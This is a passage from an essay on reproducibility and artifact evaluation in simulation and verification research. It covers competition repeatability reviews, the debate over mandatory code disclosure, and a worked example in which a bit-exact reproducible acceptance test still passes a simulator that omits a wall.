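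All eleven entries in 2026 passed. They came from seven programs, some of which entered more than one category. Authors can revise and resubmit after a failure, so the perfect score doesn't show how often code works at the first attempt. Four of the seven competition categories had no entries in the repeatability evaluation, including the category for systems whose variables change at constant rates. Yet *ARCH-COMP 26 PCDB Results* (Bu, 2026), the report on that category, states that an independent repeatability evaluation verified its results. The two reports conflict, so a reader should look for the particular program in the archive before relying on such a statement.

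Other venues emphasise different parts of the release. Since 2026, SV-COMP, a software verification competition, has required a public Zenodo archive with a short test script and a licence that lets anyone reproduce and evaluate the program. ESWEEK, a group of embedded systems conferences, asked authors in 2025 to keep the complete evaluation within 30 minutes. Aguilar Martín's recorded simulation sweeps for the cart, pendulum and patch field took 4.8 hours in total, so reviewers with 30 minutes could rebuild the figures and re-run a few cells but not repeat all the sweeps. DSN's 2026 *Artifacts Call For Contributions* reserves the "Replicated" badge for studies by other researchers and does not award it during artifact review.

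These reviews mostly cover the first three steps of the sequence and a change of machine. ARCH-COMP went further in one category by adding secret benchmarks just before the evaluation, so authors could not tune their programs to them.

### Whether exact re-runs are worth the effort

Some researchers doubt that this work deserves so much attention. Huang and Cetinkaya summarise the objections of Drummond, who argues that the reproducible-research movement has too much influence over which papers get published, and that checking code adds to reviewers' workload when the wider scientific community can judge an idea after publication. He also thinks the demand for open code reflects a narrow view of how science works. Fanelli disputes the evidence for a general "reproducibility crisis", and Leonelli warns that uniform rules can disadvantage researchers with fewer resources.

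*Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (2021) argues that outsiders do not need the original code to verify a simulation. Verification means checking whether the code correctly implements the description in the paper. Someone can do this by reading the code, or by writing a new program from the description and comparing the results.

This works well when the results agree. When they differ, reading the original code is often the quickest way to find out why. The 70 unexplained failures in the biology study show how hard that can be without a complete account of the original calculation. In the cart experiment, a reviewer whose new planner showed no effect could read the code and find the difference in the candidate plans within minutes.

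The objection about workload is strongest for full re-runs. Rebuilding figures or running one short test takes little time, and ARCH-COMP shows that a server can do much of the rest. Huang and Cetinkaya accept that confidential or sensitive work cannot always be reproducible, and treat reproduction as a voluntary service to science. They also note that researchers are often the first to benefit, when they return to their own old simulations.

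Drummond's critics should concede that an exact re-run is weak evidence for a scientific claim, because it cannot show that the experiment tested the right thing. It can show that the reported number came from the released code, which a reader needs to know before investigating further.

### A repeatable test that passes an unsafe model

Suppose a laboratory certifies a simulator with the cart's acceptance test. The cart never touches the wall in the test's sample, so a program that omits the wall gets a perfect score. The laboratory releases the program, seeds, code and container, and ten other laboratories reproduce the score bit for bit. All eleven have tested the same 40 rollouts, so the ten repetitions add no evidence about the wall, and the planner still drives the cart into it.

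New seeds would help, but perhaps not enough. If each of the ten laboratories drew its own 40 rollouts, the miss formula gives a chance of about 1 per cent that none of them would find the wall at 8. With the wall at 10, which random rollouts reach less often, the chance is 38 per cent, so all ten laboratories could plausibly approve the unsafe program.

Random pushes rarely take the cart where the planner takes it. Aguilar Martín calculated the region where the acceptance test could reliably rule out an error as large as the missing wall, assuming that a model's predictions change only gradually between neighbouring states and actions. That region contained 1.9 per cent of the points at which the misled planner queried its model.

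A reviewer of a safety claim should therefore change both the seeds and the source of the test data. Here, it is enough to let the planner use the approved program in the true cart and compare each predicted step with what happens. The planner hit the wall in all 20 published episodes, so a single episode would very probably expose the error, which did not show up in thousands of matching transitions.
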